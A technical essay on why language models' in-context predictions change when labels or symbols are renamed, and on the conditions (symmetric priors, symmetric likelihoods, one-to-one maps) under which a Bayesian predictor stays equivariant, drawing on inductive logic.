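# Surface-form sensitivity of in-context learning and the relabelling invariance of Bayesian models

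## In-context learning, Bayesian prediction and relabelling

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). It became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The user writes a few inputs with their answers, then a new input, and the model continues the text with an answer. Researchers often describe this as Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about the task and the answer is a prediction based on that evidence.

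Under certain conditions, a Bayesian prediction depends only on the pattern in the data, so consistently replacing the symbols with others gives the same prediction in the new symbols. Language models often behave differently, and their answers can change when someone renames the labels, recodes the words or alters the layout. Some of this sensitivity may be sound Bayesian behaviour, because names carry information, but it is hard to distinguish from sensitivity that may come from the way the network computes.

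A small prompt shows the problem. It contains two film reviews with labels and a third review that still needs one.

| Review | Usual labels | Swapped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | foo |
| "Two hours of boredom." | negative | positive | bar |
| "I loved every minute." | ? | ? | ? |

In every version, one label word goes with praise and the other with complaint. A predictor that used only this relation would answer "positive", "negative" and "foo" respectively, with equal confidence. The three versions are relabellings of one another, meaning that each becomes another through a consistent one-to-one replacement of symbols throughout the prompt. A predictor is equivariant if relabelling the input relabels the prediction in the same way and changes nothing else. The relabelling gap is the change in accuracy or predicted probability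 that remains after translating the answer back into the original labels.

But it isn't clear that the confidence should be equal. "Positive" goes with praise in most English text, so two examples that break this pattern might reflect a deliberate new convention or a mistake.

### The prompt as evidence

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For the review prompt, only the probabilities of the two label words matter.

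A Bayesian model computes such probabilities from a set of hypotheses. Suppose there are only two. Under the usual reading, a favourable review gets the label "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for an unfavourable review. Under the swapped reading, the two labels are exchanged. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the model sees any examples, say 0.98 for the usual reading and 0.02 for the swapped one.

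The likelihood is the probability of the examples under a hypothesis. With the usual labels, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the usual reading and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the swapped reading. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the examples. Here the posterior of the usual reading is more than 0.999. The posterior predictive is the probability of the next outcome, averaged over the hypotheses with the posterior as weights. The posterior predictive probability that the third review is labelled "positive" is 0.90.

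Swapping the labels exchanges the two likelihoods but leaves the prior unchanged. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for the usual reading and 0.02 × 0.81 = 0.0162 for the swapped one, so the swapped reading has a posterior of only 0.62. The probability of the correct answer, "negative", is 0.60. With "foo" and "bar" there is no reason to favour either pairing, so each has a prior of 0.5, and the probability of "foo" is 0.89.

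So an exact Bayesian calculation gives a relabelling gap of 0.30 between the usual and swapped prompts, and a negligible gap between the usual and arbitrary prompts. The first gap shrinks with more evidence. After four swapped examples instead of two, the correct answer has a probability of 0.89. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general enough that a change in the answer when the names change does not by itself show that a model is not Bayesian.

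### Inferring a latent task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the Bayesian account its best-known form. Their starting point is that a document hangs together. A biography on Wikipedia tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts its next words well has to pick up on that pattern. They treat the pattern as a latent concept, meaning a variable that shapes the text without appearing in it. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" then gives evidence about the concept, and "Polish" follows. In symbols, with θ for the concept:

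p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the posterior predictive again, with a very large family of possible tasks in place of two readings of a label.

The theory is difficult because prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography, for example, would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by stepping through unseen states, and that the language model fits this mixture exactly. After n examples, the weight of an alternative concept relative to the true one behaves like exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero for every alternative, their relative weights shrink towards zero, leaving only the true concept.

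That happens when each example carries enough signal. The signal is a KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. For every rival, the KL divergence summed over the tokens of an example must exceed the error from the unnatural joins between examples.

For relabelling, the theorem's conditions matter more than its main result. The theorem covers only the most probable answer in the limit of infinitely many examples, so it does not guarantee equal probabilities after two examples. It also assumes that the task in the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining text. Xie and colleagues tested that assumption on a small artificial language built from five concepts. Transformers (the network design behind most large language models) learned in context on this language, and their accuracy rose with the number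 and length of the examples. In-context learning failed on prompts from five random concepts outside the family.

Taken literally, then, the account covers the "foo" and "bar" prompt only if "sort reviews into foo and bar" was already a possible concept. To address this, Stanford AI Lab suggests in a post explaining the framework that a concept may combine several latent variables, such as one for syntax and one for semantics, and that general operations like permuting labels can combine with tasks the model already knows. This seems plausible only as a sketch, since the post leaves modelling unseen tasks to further work.

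According to the same post, the inputs, the set of possible outputs, the format and the pairing of inputs with outputs all help to locate the concept. Surface form (the particular tokens and layout of the prompt) is therefore evidence in this account, and a Bayesian language model of this kind should react to it.

### The account in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences are narrower and more exact. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, make a claim about the function from prompt to prediction, not about a posterior over the network's weights. The argument is that training penalises a model by its log loss, and for any fixed prompt, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is the true conditional probability of the answer. If training draws its tasks from a prior, that conditional probability is the posterior predictive. This does not guarantee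 that a real network reaches the optimum, so Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known posteriors. The networks matched the exact answers to within about a thousandth of a bit.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the same idea to split an in-context learner's error under squared loss into two parts. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the posterior variance is uncertainty about the task that no predictor could remove. Wakayama and Suzuki prove bounds on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention.

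All of this is relative to a prior, which comes from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as amortized inference, which is learned once, then reused, and inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture. Those assumptions can change even during training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks that included predicting sequences of balls drawn from urns, and found that the networks moved between two Bayesian predictors. One is a memorizing predictor with a prior over the particular urns in the training set, and the other is a generalizing predictor with a flat prior over all possible urns. If the colours of the balls are renamed, the generalizing predictor gives the same forecast with the new names. The memorizing predictor will usually give a different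 forecast, because the renamed urn may not be one it has stored.

The evidence is more mixed for general-purpose language models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result of Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that several models broke an identity that exact Bayesian predictions must satisfy, especially over longer sequences. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept such failures but defend the weaker claim that they add little to the models' log loss. After 256 observations of a two-symbol sequence, the log loss of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 0.020 bits per step higher than that of the Bayesian predictions, once the researchers had mixed one per cent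 of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions as a floor on the probabilities.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with and without reasoning, which older work could not do. They gave the models an invented protein-classification problem, including the prior and likelihoods, and had them write out the posterior. Without reasoning, all five models diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three that supported it came close to the exact answer, and with a Python environment Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a version that has no closed-form solution. These results are good evidence that current models can carry out Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence about the latent-task account, because working through a formula in text is a different process from predicting the next token straight after the examples.

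### Four changes that pass for one

People use "surface change" for at least four things, and a Bayesian model treats them differently.

The case in the table is renaming the labels, which keeps the pairing between reviews and classes. Giving each review a random label destroys that pairing and cannot be undone, so results on random labels do not measure a relabelling gap.

Renaming the input words is a more drastic change. For some tasks it should make no difference. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a rule that returns whatever followed the query token earlier, so "ab … a" gives "b" and "uv … u" gives "v". Renaming does matter for the film reviews. If a code replaces "loved" with an invented word, the link between "loved" and praise is lost, and two examples do not restore it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* allows only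 relabellings that preserve the fixed relations between tokens on which a task relies, because any other relabelling produces a different task.

Changes of layout and answer symbols include writing "Text:" instead of "Review:", replacing a line break with a semicolon, or asking for A or B instead of a word. Some changes replace one symbol with another and are relabellings in the strict sense, while others move or delete parts of the text. Layout can also be informative. Xie and colleagues must assume that the delimiter between examples is not much more likely under one concept than under another, because a delimiter that looks like part of the input could distort the inference.

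Reordering the examples is a different symmetry from relabelling. A relabelling g replaces each symbol xᵢ with g(xᵢ) in the same position, while a reordering σ only changes the positions of the symbols. The joint probability is invariant under g if p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)). The examples are exchangeable if p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every σ.

Invariance to order and invariance to relabelling do not imply each other. The calculation with the two readings multiplies likelihoods, so its answer does not depend on the order of the reviews, but swapping the labels changed that answer from 0.90 to 0.60. The reverse holds for a predictor that learns which letter tends to follow which, starting from a prior that treats all letters alike. Renaming the letters changes only the names in its forecasts, but shuffling the sequence destroys the pattern those forecasts rely on.

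The Bayesian answer may depend on the order of the examples, even when they look like an unordered set. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that their ideal predictor ignores order when the examples are independent given the task, and note that dependence between examples can remove this property. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the pretraining distribution creates such dependence because each example follows on from the one before. Their trained transformer's accuracy differed by 10 to 40 per cent between orderings of the same four examples. How much of this variation would also occur with an exact posterior is a separate question from how much a relabelling should matter.

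### Levels of explanation, and leakage

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate this solution. The implementation level describes how the system is physically realised, which for a language model means its artificial neurons and their weights.

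The claim that language models are Bayesian can be made at more than one level. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that Bayes' rule may specify the best solution to a problem, or it may describe a procedure that a system follows, weighing hypotheses one by one. The training argument of Agarwal and colleagues is at the computational level, since it identifies the best prediction but not the steps that produce it. A network could match the posterior predictive closely without containing anything that resembles a list of hypotheses. Ku and colleagues recommend the Bayesian solution as a benchmark even for systems that only roughly approximate it, because the deviations show which behaviour needs an explanation at a lower level.

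Implementation-level leakage is a deviation of this kind, in which a prediction depends on token identity because of how the network computes, and the stated prior and likelihood do not justify that dependence. Suppose a language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with the usual labels and 0.45 with the swapped ones. The two-hypothesis calculation accounts for 0.30 of this 0.45 gap. The remaining 0.15 could be leakage, or the prior of 0.98 could be wrong.

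The definition includes the word "stated" because whether an effect counts as leakage depends on which Bayesian model one is prepared to defend. In an example from Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. If the stated likelihood treats the list as fixing the count exactly, no reasonable prior over numbers can produce this difference, so it is leakage. If the stated likelihood allows for an imprecise count, a prior favouring "30" may explain much of the difference.

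Despite its name, leakage of this kind can arise at either of Marr's two lower levels. Neural networks blur the line between them, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge. The vector that a network stores for the token "positive" is both a representation, which is algorithmic, and a set of weights, which is implementational. The choice of description matters little, since the relevant contrast is with the computational level.

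Leakage in this sense is also distinct from test-data contamination, often called "data leakage" in machine learning, in which test questions appear in the training data. Contamination can also produce a relabelling gap, because a model that has memorised a benchmark question may answer it correctly in the original words and fail when those words are changed. Researchers therefore need to check for contamination before attributing a gap on a public benchmark to in-context learning.

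## When relabelling leaves a Bayesian prediction unchanged

If someone renames the symbols in a data set and rewrites the Bayesian model to match, the prediction always carries over into the new names. If they keep the model as it was, the prediction carries over only when the model has a particular symmetry. The two claims are easy to confuse because people express both by saying that Bayesian inference does not depend on names. Tests of language models rename the prompt and keep the network's weights, so they rely on the second claim.

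### Rewriting the model along with the data

Suppose someone recodes a record of coin tosses from H and T to 1 and 0. Under each hypothesis about the coin, the recoded model gives "1" the probability that "H" had before. Every likelihood is therefore the same, and the prior over hypotheses has not changed, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior. This holds for any prior, however lopsided.

The lecture notes *Chapter 2 Principles for Statistical Inference* call this the Transformation Principle, a name taken from Dawid. They combine it with the Distribution Principle, the principle that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities under each hypothesis matter for inference. Together these imply that two outcomes x and x′ support the same conclusions if they are equally probable under every hypothesis. The proof uses the relabelling that swaps x and x′ and leaves all other outcomes unchanged.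 In this special case, rewriting the model to match the swap gives back the original model, because x and x′ are equally probable under every hypothesis. Observing x′ is therefore equivalent to observing x.

Zhou and Nayak (2014), in *On the equivariance criterion in statistical prediction*, distinguish functional from formal equivariance. Functional equivariance means that a decision should not depend on the units or coordinates used to state the problem. Formal equivariance means that two problems with the same structure call for the same decision rule. An analyst who converts both the data and the model needs only functional equivariance. Reusing the old rule on the converted data also requires formal equivariance, which applies only if the conversion preserves the structure of the problem. In particular, for every hypothesis about the original data, the model must already contain a hypothesis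 that describes the converted data.

Rewriting a model in an equivalent form is guaranteed to leave its predictions unchanged when the calculations are exact, but approximations can break this guarantee. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, examined a method that averages the answers of several candidate statistical programs written by a language model. Each program's weight depends on an estimate of how probable it makes the data. Xu took a textbook model of results from eight schools, wrote it in two standard forms, and checked at 200,000 points that the forms agreed to within rounding error. Exact calculation would give them equal weight. A common approximation gave one form 6.1 times the weight of the other, and a better approximation, closer to the one the published method uses, still gave a ratio of 1.9. For some other models, the opposite form got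 more weight. Both forms have the same prior and likelihood, so the difference provably comes from the computation alone, which makes it the same kind of fault as implementation-level leakage in a language model.

A neural network can also be relabelled. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified transformer, rearranging the weights to match a renamed vocabulary produces exactly the renamed predictions. This result doesn't guarantee that the network will pass a test of surface sensitivity, because such a test changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed.

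### Keeping the model and renaming only the data

In this section, D is the observed data, y is a possible next outcome, θ is a hypothesis, π is the prior and g is the relabelling. gD is the data with every symbol renamed, and gθ is the hypothesis with its symbols renamed. If θ gives heads a probability of 0.7 and g swaps heads and tails, then gθ gives tails a probability of 0.7. Every gθ must be among the model's hypotheses, and every hypothesis must be the renamed version of exactly one hypothesis (possibly itself).

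The theorem has two conditions. The likelihood condition is that renaming the data and the hypothesis together changes no probability:

p(gx | gθ) = p(x | θ) for every sequence x and every θ

The prior condition is that a hypothesis and its renamed version are equally probable in advance, which makes the prior symmetric under g:

π(gθ) = π(θ) for every θ

It follows that

π(gθ | gD) = π(θ | D) and p(gy | gD) = p(y | D)

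To prove the equation for the posterior, start with Bayes' rule for the renamed data:

π(gθ | gD) = p(gD | gθ) π(gθ) / Σ p(gD | θ′) π(θ′)

In the numerator, p(gD | gθ) equals p(D | θ) by the likelihood condition, and π(gθ) equals π(θ) by the prior condition. The denominator sums over all hypotheses θ′. Each θ′ is the renamed version gη of exactly one hypothesis η, so the sum equals Σ p(gD | gη) π(gη) over all η. Applying both conditions to every term gives Σ p(D | η) π(η), which is p(D). The fraction is therefore p(D | θ) π(θ) / p(D), which is π(θ | D).

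The prediction is an average over hypotheses:

p(gy | gD) = Σ p(gy | gD, gθ) π(gθ | gD)

The likelihood condition holds for every sequence, including D followed by y, so p(gy | gD, gθ) equals p(y | D, θ). The weights π(gθ | gD) equal π(θ | D), as just proved. The sum therefore equals p(y | D).

The proof uses the prior condition only to find the posterior. It uses the likelihood condition both to find the posterior and to turn it into a prediction. Unlike Wakayama and Suzuki's result about order, the proof does not assume that the examples are independent.

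The result is equivariance, because the probability stays the same only when the answer is relabelled along with the data. Literal invariance would require p(y | gD) = p(y | D), so someone who forecast heads after a run of heads would have to forecast heads just as confidently after a run of tails.

Dax, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Group equivariant neural posterior estimation*, give the version of the posterior result for continuous transformations. In one of their examples, which involves locating an object in an image, shifting the image shifts the inferred position by the same distance, as long as the prior favours no position. They note that a prior that favours some positions breaks the exact equivariance, even if the likelihood is symmetric.

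In the film review example, the likelihood condition holds but the prior condition fails, because the prior strongly favours the usual reading. This causes the entire gap between the usual and swapped prompts. If the prior for the swapped prompt favoured the swapped reading just as strongly, there would be no gap.

### Two priors for one coin

Anna and Tom each want to forecast the next toss of a coin. Both model the tosses as independent given θ, the coin's unknown probability of heads. A sequence with h heads and t tails has likelihood θ^h (1 − θ)^t. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" exchanges h with t and θ with 1 − θ, which leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood condition holds for both of them.

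They differ in their priors. A Beta(a, b) prior is a distribution over θ that acts like a earlier heads and b earlier tails added to the count:

P(heads) = (a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

Anna has a flat Beta(1, 1) prior over a coin's probability of heads. After three heads and one tail, her probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 4/6. If someone swaps the names "heads" and "tails", the record contains three tails and one head, and her probability of tails is 4/6.

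Tom has a Beta(8, 2) prior because he expects the coin to favour heads. After three heads and one tail, his probability of heads is (8 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 11/14. If we swap the names in the data, so that he sees three tails and one head, his probability of tails is (2 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 5/14, and he still thinks heads is more likely. Tom applied Bayes' rule exactly both times, but his forecasts are not equivariant.

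| Prior | P(heads) after three heads and one tail | P(tails) after three tails and one head | Relabelling gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 8/14 | 8/14 | 0 |
| Beta(8, 2), kept after the swap | 11/14 | 5/14 | 6/14 |
| Beta(8, 2), rewritten as Beta(2, 8) after the swap | 11/14 | 11/14 | 0 |

The Beta(5, 5) row shows that a symmetric prior need not be flat, though people often assume it is. Beta(5, 5) is concentrated around θ = 0.5, a fair coin, but swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged. A prior that puts half its weight on θ = 0.9 and half on θ = 0.1 is also symmetric, and it gives a fair coin zero probability.

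For any Beta prior, the gap after n tosses is (a − b) / (a + b + n), whatever their outcomes. Tom's gap is 0.43 after four tosses and about 0.05 after a hundred. An asymmetric Beta prior therefore matters most in short prompts.

Some language models resemble Tom. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of biased coin flips and found that the models often had biased priors. Given flips in the prompt, the models broadly followed Bayesian updating, and their departures from it came mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updates. If so, swapping "heads" and "tails" should produce a gap in such a model's predictions even where its updating is sound.

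### Asymmetry in the likelihood

The likelihood, as well as the prior, can make a Bayesian model's prediction change under relabelling. Suppose an observer records one head in ten as a tail but never records a tail as a head, and the prior over θ, the coin's true probability of heads, is flat. The probability that the next record matches the first is 0.60 after a recorded head and 0.67 after a recorded tail. The likelihood condition fails because a recorded head has probability 0.9θ under θ, while a recorded tail has probability 0.1 + 0.9θ under the swapped hypothesis 1 − θ.

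We can also describe the same model with φ = 0.9θ, the probability that the observer records a head. The likelihood is then symmetric and the prior is asymmetric, because φ ranges only from 0 to 0.9, but the forecasts are identical. Whether an asymmetry counts as part of the prior or the likelihood therefore depends partly on the choice of parameters. The probability that the model gives to whole sequences of data does not depend on that choice, which suggests a condition that doesn't refer to hypotheses: the joint probability of the data is invariant under g. If this holds, dividing the probability of gD followed by gy by the probability of gD gives p(gy | gD) = p(y | D). Conversely, if the predictions are equivariant after every possible data set, including an empty one, then the joint probability is invariant under g, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its step-by-step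 predictions.

*Equivariant Learning of Stochastic Fields* (2020) proves that a distribution over random functions is symmetric if and only if the map from data to posterior is equivariant. Equivariance implies symmetry almost immediately, because the posterior given an empty data set is the prior. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) has a similar equivalence with a further invariance condition. It also argues that when the symmetry is only approximate, building it into a predictor can still help the predictor generalise.

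The converse requires equivariance after every data set, which no experiment can check. A model with an asymmetric prior may show no gap on a particular prompt, for instance because the examples have already ruled out the hypotheses where the prior is asymmetric.

### Factors that cancel

A classification task doesn't require whole sequences to have the same probability after relabelling. The film-review model only has to predict the labels, not the reviews. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) makes the general point that the distribution of an answer given its input can be equivariant even if the distribution of the inputs is not symmetric.

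Suppose a code replaces the common word "film" with the rare word "ocelot" throughout the prompt. The coded reviews are much less probable as pieces of text. But if they are less probable by the same factor under every hypothesis about the labels, that factor multiplies every term in Bayes' rule, above and below the line, and cancels. The posterior result therefore needs only a weaker likelihood condition:

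p(gD | gθ) = c(D) p(D | θ)

Here c(D) may depend on the data but not on the hypothesis. The label prediction is also equivariant if renaming preserves the label's probability given the review and the hypothesis.

This limits how much a Bayesian defence of language models can attribute to word frequency. A rare word justifies a different answer only if it is rarer under some hypotheses than under others. That can happen in the account of Xie and colleagues, where the inputs help to identify the task. But anyone who appeals to that account should be able to say which hypotheses make the word more likely.

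A factor of the same kind appears when outcomes are continuous. Converting heights from inches to centimetres spreads the same probability over a range 2.54 times as long, so the probability density at each point falls by a factor of 2.54. The Jacobian of a transformation measures this stretching. *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) assumes a Jacobian factor that does not depend on the parameters and shows that it cancels in a ratio of likelihoods. It cancels from the posterior over hypotheses for the same reason, but remains in the predictive density of a continuous outcome and in the probability density of the data as a whole. *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* (2016) therefore describes the density of the data as invariant up to a multiplicative constant.

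If the hypotheses form a continuous range, the prior condition needs a Jacobian too. This makes no difference for the coin, since replacing θ with 1 − θ reverses the range from 0 to 1 without stretching it. Tokens are discrete, so renaming them involves no Jacobian. A finite vocabulary also always has a probability distribution that gives every name the same probability, whereas no probability distribution on an infinite line stays the same under every shift.

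### Why the map must be one-to-one

If someone replaces both "heads" and "tails" with "toss", the record of four tosses reads "toss, toss, toss, toss". Every hypothesis about the coin gives this record a probability of 1, so the posterior equals the prior, and Anna and Tom learn nothing about the coin. The theorem does not apply because its likelihood condition fails when "heads", which had probability θ, is replaced by "toss", which has probability 1.

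Merging only some of the symbols can be just as damaging. Suppose an urn contains red, green and blue balls, and there are two equally probable hypotheses about their proportions. Under hypothesis A they are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and under hypothesis B they are 50, 10 and 40 per cent. Drawing one green ball raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. If the record uses "dark" for both green and blue, the same draw leaves A at 0.5, because half the balls are dark under either hypothesis. When A is true, a draw provides on average 0.6 bits of evidence against B (the KL divergence) before the merger and none after it.

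Some mergers are harmless. If green and blue balls each make up 25 per cent of the total under one hypothesis and 40 per cent under another, drawing either colour favours the second hypothesis by the same ratio, so recording both as "dark" loses nothing relevant. Statisticians call a summary sufficient when it keeps everything in the data that bears on the hypotheses. By the sufficiency principle in *Chapter 2 Principles for Statistical Inference*, an inference from such a summary should match the inference from the full data. The usual summary of coin tosses, which records the numbers of heads and tails but not their order, is an example. Whether a merger is harmless depends on the hypotheses, whereas a one-to-one relabelling preserves the evidence about any set of hypotheses.

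Replacing symbols at random destroys evidence in a different way. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares two codes for the words in a prompt. In the reversible code, each chosen token has one fixed substitute, so "school" might become "apple" wherever it occurs. Undoing this code and then applying the original rule from texts to labels gives the right label for every coded text. In the irreversible code, each occurrence of "school" gets a fresh random substitute, so nobody can recover the original text or the rule. Results with the irreversible code therefore serve only as a baseline.

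A reversible code preserves the information in the prompt but does not guarantee the same prediction. A Bayesian model that is not given the code must spread probability over many possible codes and infer the right one from the examples, so its accuracy can fall even when its inference is correct.

An experimenter can easily merge two words by accident. Replacing "good" with "bad" throughout a set of reviews does this if some of the reviews already contain "bad". The replacement is one-to-one only if the original "bad" also becomes something else. The code of Fang and colleagues rules out such collisions by using the chosen tokens themselves, in a different order, as the substitutes. If "school" becomes "apple", "apple" need not become "school".

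### Which relabellings are admissible

The strongest form of the symmetry allows any renaming at all. D'Angelo and colleagues define label symmetry as the property that

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(σ(x₁), …, σ(x_T))

for every permutation σ of the vocabulary. A permutation is a one-to-one relabelling of the vocabulary onto itself. Under label symmetry, the probability of a sequence depends only on which of its positions hold the same token. With an alphabet of a, b and c, for example, "aba" must be exactly as probable as "bcb", though it may be more or less probable than "aab". There are 27 sequences of three letters, and label symmetry leaves them at most five different probabilities, one for each pattern of repeats.

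D'Angelo and colleagues derive label symmetry for Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends on the last few tokens. Each hypothesis is a table of transition probabilities, and renaming the tokens gives a table with the same numbers under different names. If the prior gives each table the same probability as its renamed versions, averaging over tables removes any preference for particular names. The tokens that start the sequence must also come from a symmetric distribution. If every sequence started with "a", renaming "a" to "b" would give a sequence with probability zero, even if the prior over tables were symmetric.

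One prior with this property is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two symbols. It adds the same imaginary count α to every symbol, so the probability of token m in the current context is

(α + number of times m followed this context) / (α × size of the vocabulary + number of times the context occurred)

With two symbols and α = 1, this is Anna's formula. If the imaginary counts differ between symbols, as Tom's 8 and 2 do, relabelling can change the prediction.

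Many tasks rely on facts about particular tokens, and label symmetry is then too much to ask. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* represents such facts as a relation R, which is a set of pairs or longer lists of tokens that belong together. A permutation is admissible if it maps every list in R to a list in R and every list outside R to a list outside R. The admissible permutations form the automorphism group of R:

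Aut(V, R) = {σ : w is in R if and only if σ(w) is in R}

V is the vocabulary and w is a list of tokens. The permutations that preserve R form a group because applying two of them in succession, or undoing one, gives another such permutation.

A vocabulary of six tokens that form three associated pairs (France and Paris, Japan and Tokyo, Peru and Lima) has 720 permutations. If the pairs have no order, as in the main case that *Invariant Learning Dynamics* analyses, 48 of these permutations are admissible. If R records which member of each pair is the capital, only six are admissible, one for each way of rearranging whole pairs. Swapping Paris with Tokyo is admissible only if France is also swapped with Japan, because otherwise France is paired with Tokyo. In a prompt that lists countries with their capitals, swapping only Paris and Tokyo turns a task that relies on knowledge of the world into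 one of learning false pairings from the examples, which would be harder for a sensible Bayesian model.

Preserving R is not enough for the theorem, because R records which tokens belong together but contains no probabilities. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* therefore assumes separately that the associations are interchangeable. In real text, Paris is far more common than Lima, so swapping the pairs changes the probability of the text even though it preserves R. If the difference in frequency is the same under every hypothesis, it cancels and the answer stays the same. Otherwise, the swap can change the answer.

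In formal languages it is often easier to say which tokens are interchangeable. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, divide the vocabulary into tokens with fixed identities and tokens that can be renamed among themselves. The expressions λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 both stand for the function that adds one to its input, so x and y are interchangeable, while "+" and "1" are fixed. Işık and Li measure how consistent a model's answers are under such renamings by translating its outputs back to the original names and counting the different answers. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. With five renamed versions of a problem and two different answers, it is 0.75. They also built a transformer and proved that renaming the interchangeable tokens in its input only renames the output, whatever data it was trained on.

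A variable's name can be useful for prediction even when it doesn't affect the program's meaning. A program runs the same way whether a variable is called "total" or "q7", but programmers tend to use "total" when they are adding things up, so the name is evidence about the next line. A model of what programmers write should therefore not be equivariant under renaming variables, although a model of what programs do should be.

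Ordinary words are related to one another in so many fixed ways that few relabellings, other than leaving every word unchanged, may preserve all of those relations. If so, replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" is not an exact symmetry of English. The theorem can still apply to a narrower model of the task, in which the only hypotheses are the two ways of matching two label words to two kinds of review, and the prior gives both the same probability.

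## Whether a prior should treat all names alike

If a prior is symmetric, renaming the data changes only the names in the forecast. Bayes' rule does not require a symmetric prior, and philosophers of probability have long argued about whether rationality does. Many accept that names should not matter to someone who knows nothing about what they stand for. It is much less clear whether names should matter to someone who does know something, or which changes of description only change names.

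### Symmetry between individuals and between predicates

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to extend logic from proof to evidence by defining how strongly observations support a hypothesis. He used a simple formal language with names for individuals (a, b, c) and predicates for their properties, such as "is green". A state-description specifies which predicates apply to each individual. Carnap required inductive logic to "treat all individuals on a par", so two state-descriptions must have the same probability if exchanging names turns one into the other.

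An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* has four individuals, a, b, c and d, and one predicate, "green", which gives 16 state-descriptions. These fall into five groups according to how many individuals are green. If a and b are green, symmetry makes "c is green" and "d is green" equally probable, but it does not determine that probability.

Carnap considered two priors. The first gives all 16 state-descriptions the same probability. The probability that c is green is then 1/2, whatever the colours of a and b, and Carnap pointed out that it would still be 1/2 for the next individual after a hundred green ones. The second, which Carnap chose, gives the five groups the same probability and divides each group's share equally among its members. If a and b are green, the probability that c is green is then 3/4, and after a hundred green individuals in a larger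 population, the probability that the next is green would be 101/102. Both priors treat all individuals alike, so symmetry between individuals does not ensure that a reasoner learns from observations.

In a prompt, the individuals are the reviews and the predicates are the labels. Symmetry between individuals is therefore exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Relabelling invariance requires symmetry between predicates, a requirement Carnap later relaxed. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that Carnap's predictions follow the rule that Anna and Tom use for the coin, in which each type of outcome starts with an imaginary count. Carnap's 1950 system sets every count to 1, which treats all types alike. His later system allows the counts to differ, so it would accept Tom's Beta(8, 2) prior.

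Pure inductive logic, which continues Carnap's programme, studies these symmetries separately. In *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic*, Paris and Vencovská (2018) imagine an agent who must assign probabilities to the sentences of a language without any interpretation of its symbols, and they describe the language as a "blank sheet". An atom, in the last row of the table, specifies for every predicate whether an individual satisfies it.

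| Principle | What can be exchanged | Statements that must be equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exchangeability | Names of individuals | "a is green and b is not"; "b is green and a is not" |
| Predicate exchangeability | Predicates | "a is green but not round"; "a is round but not green" |
| Strong negation | A predicate and its negation | "a is green"; "a is not green" |
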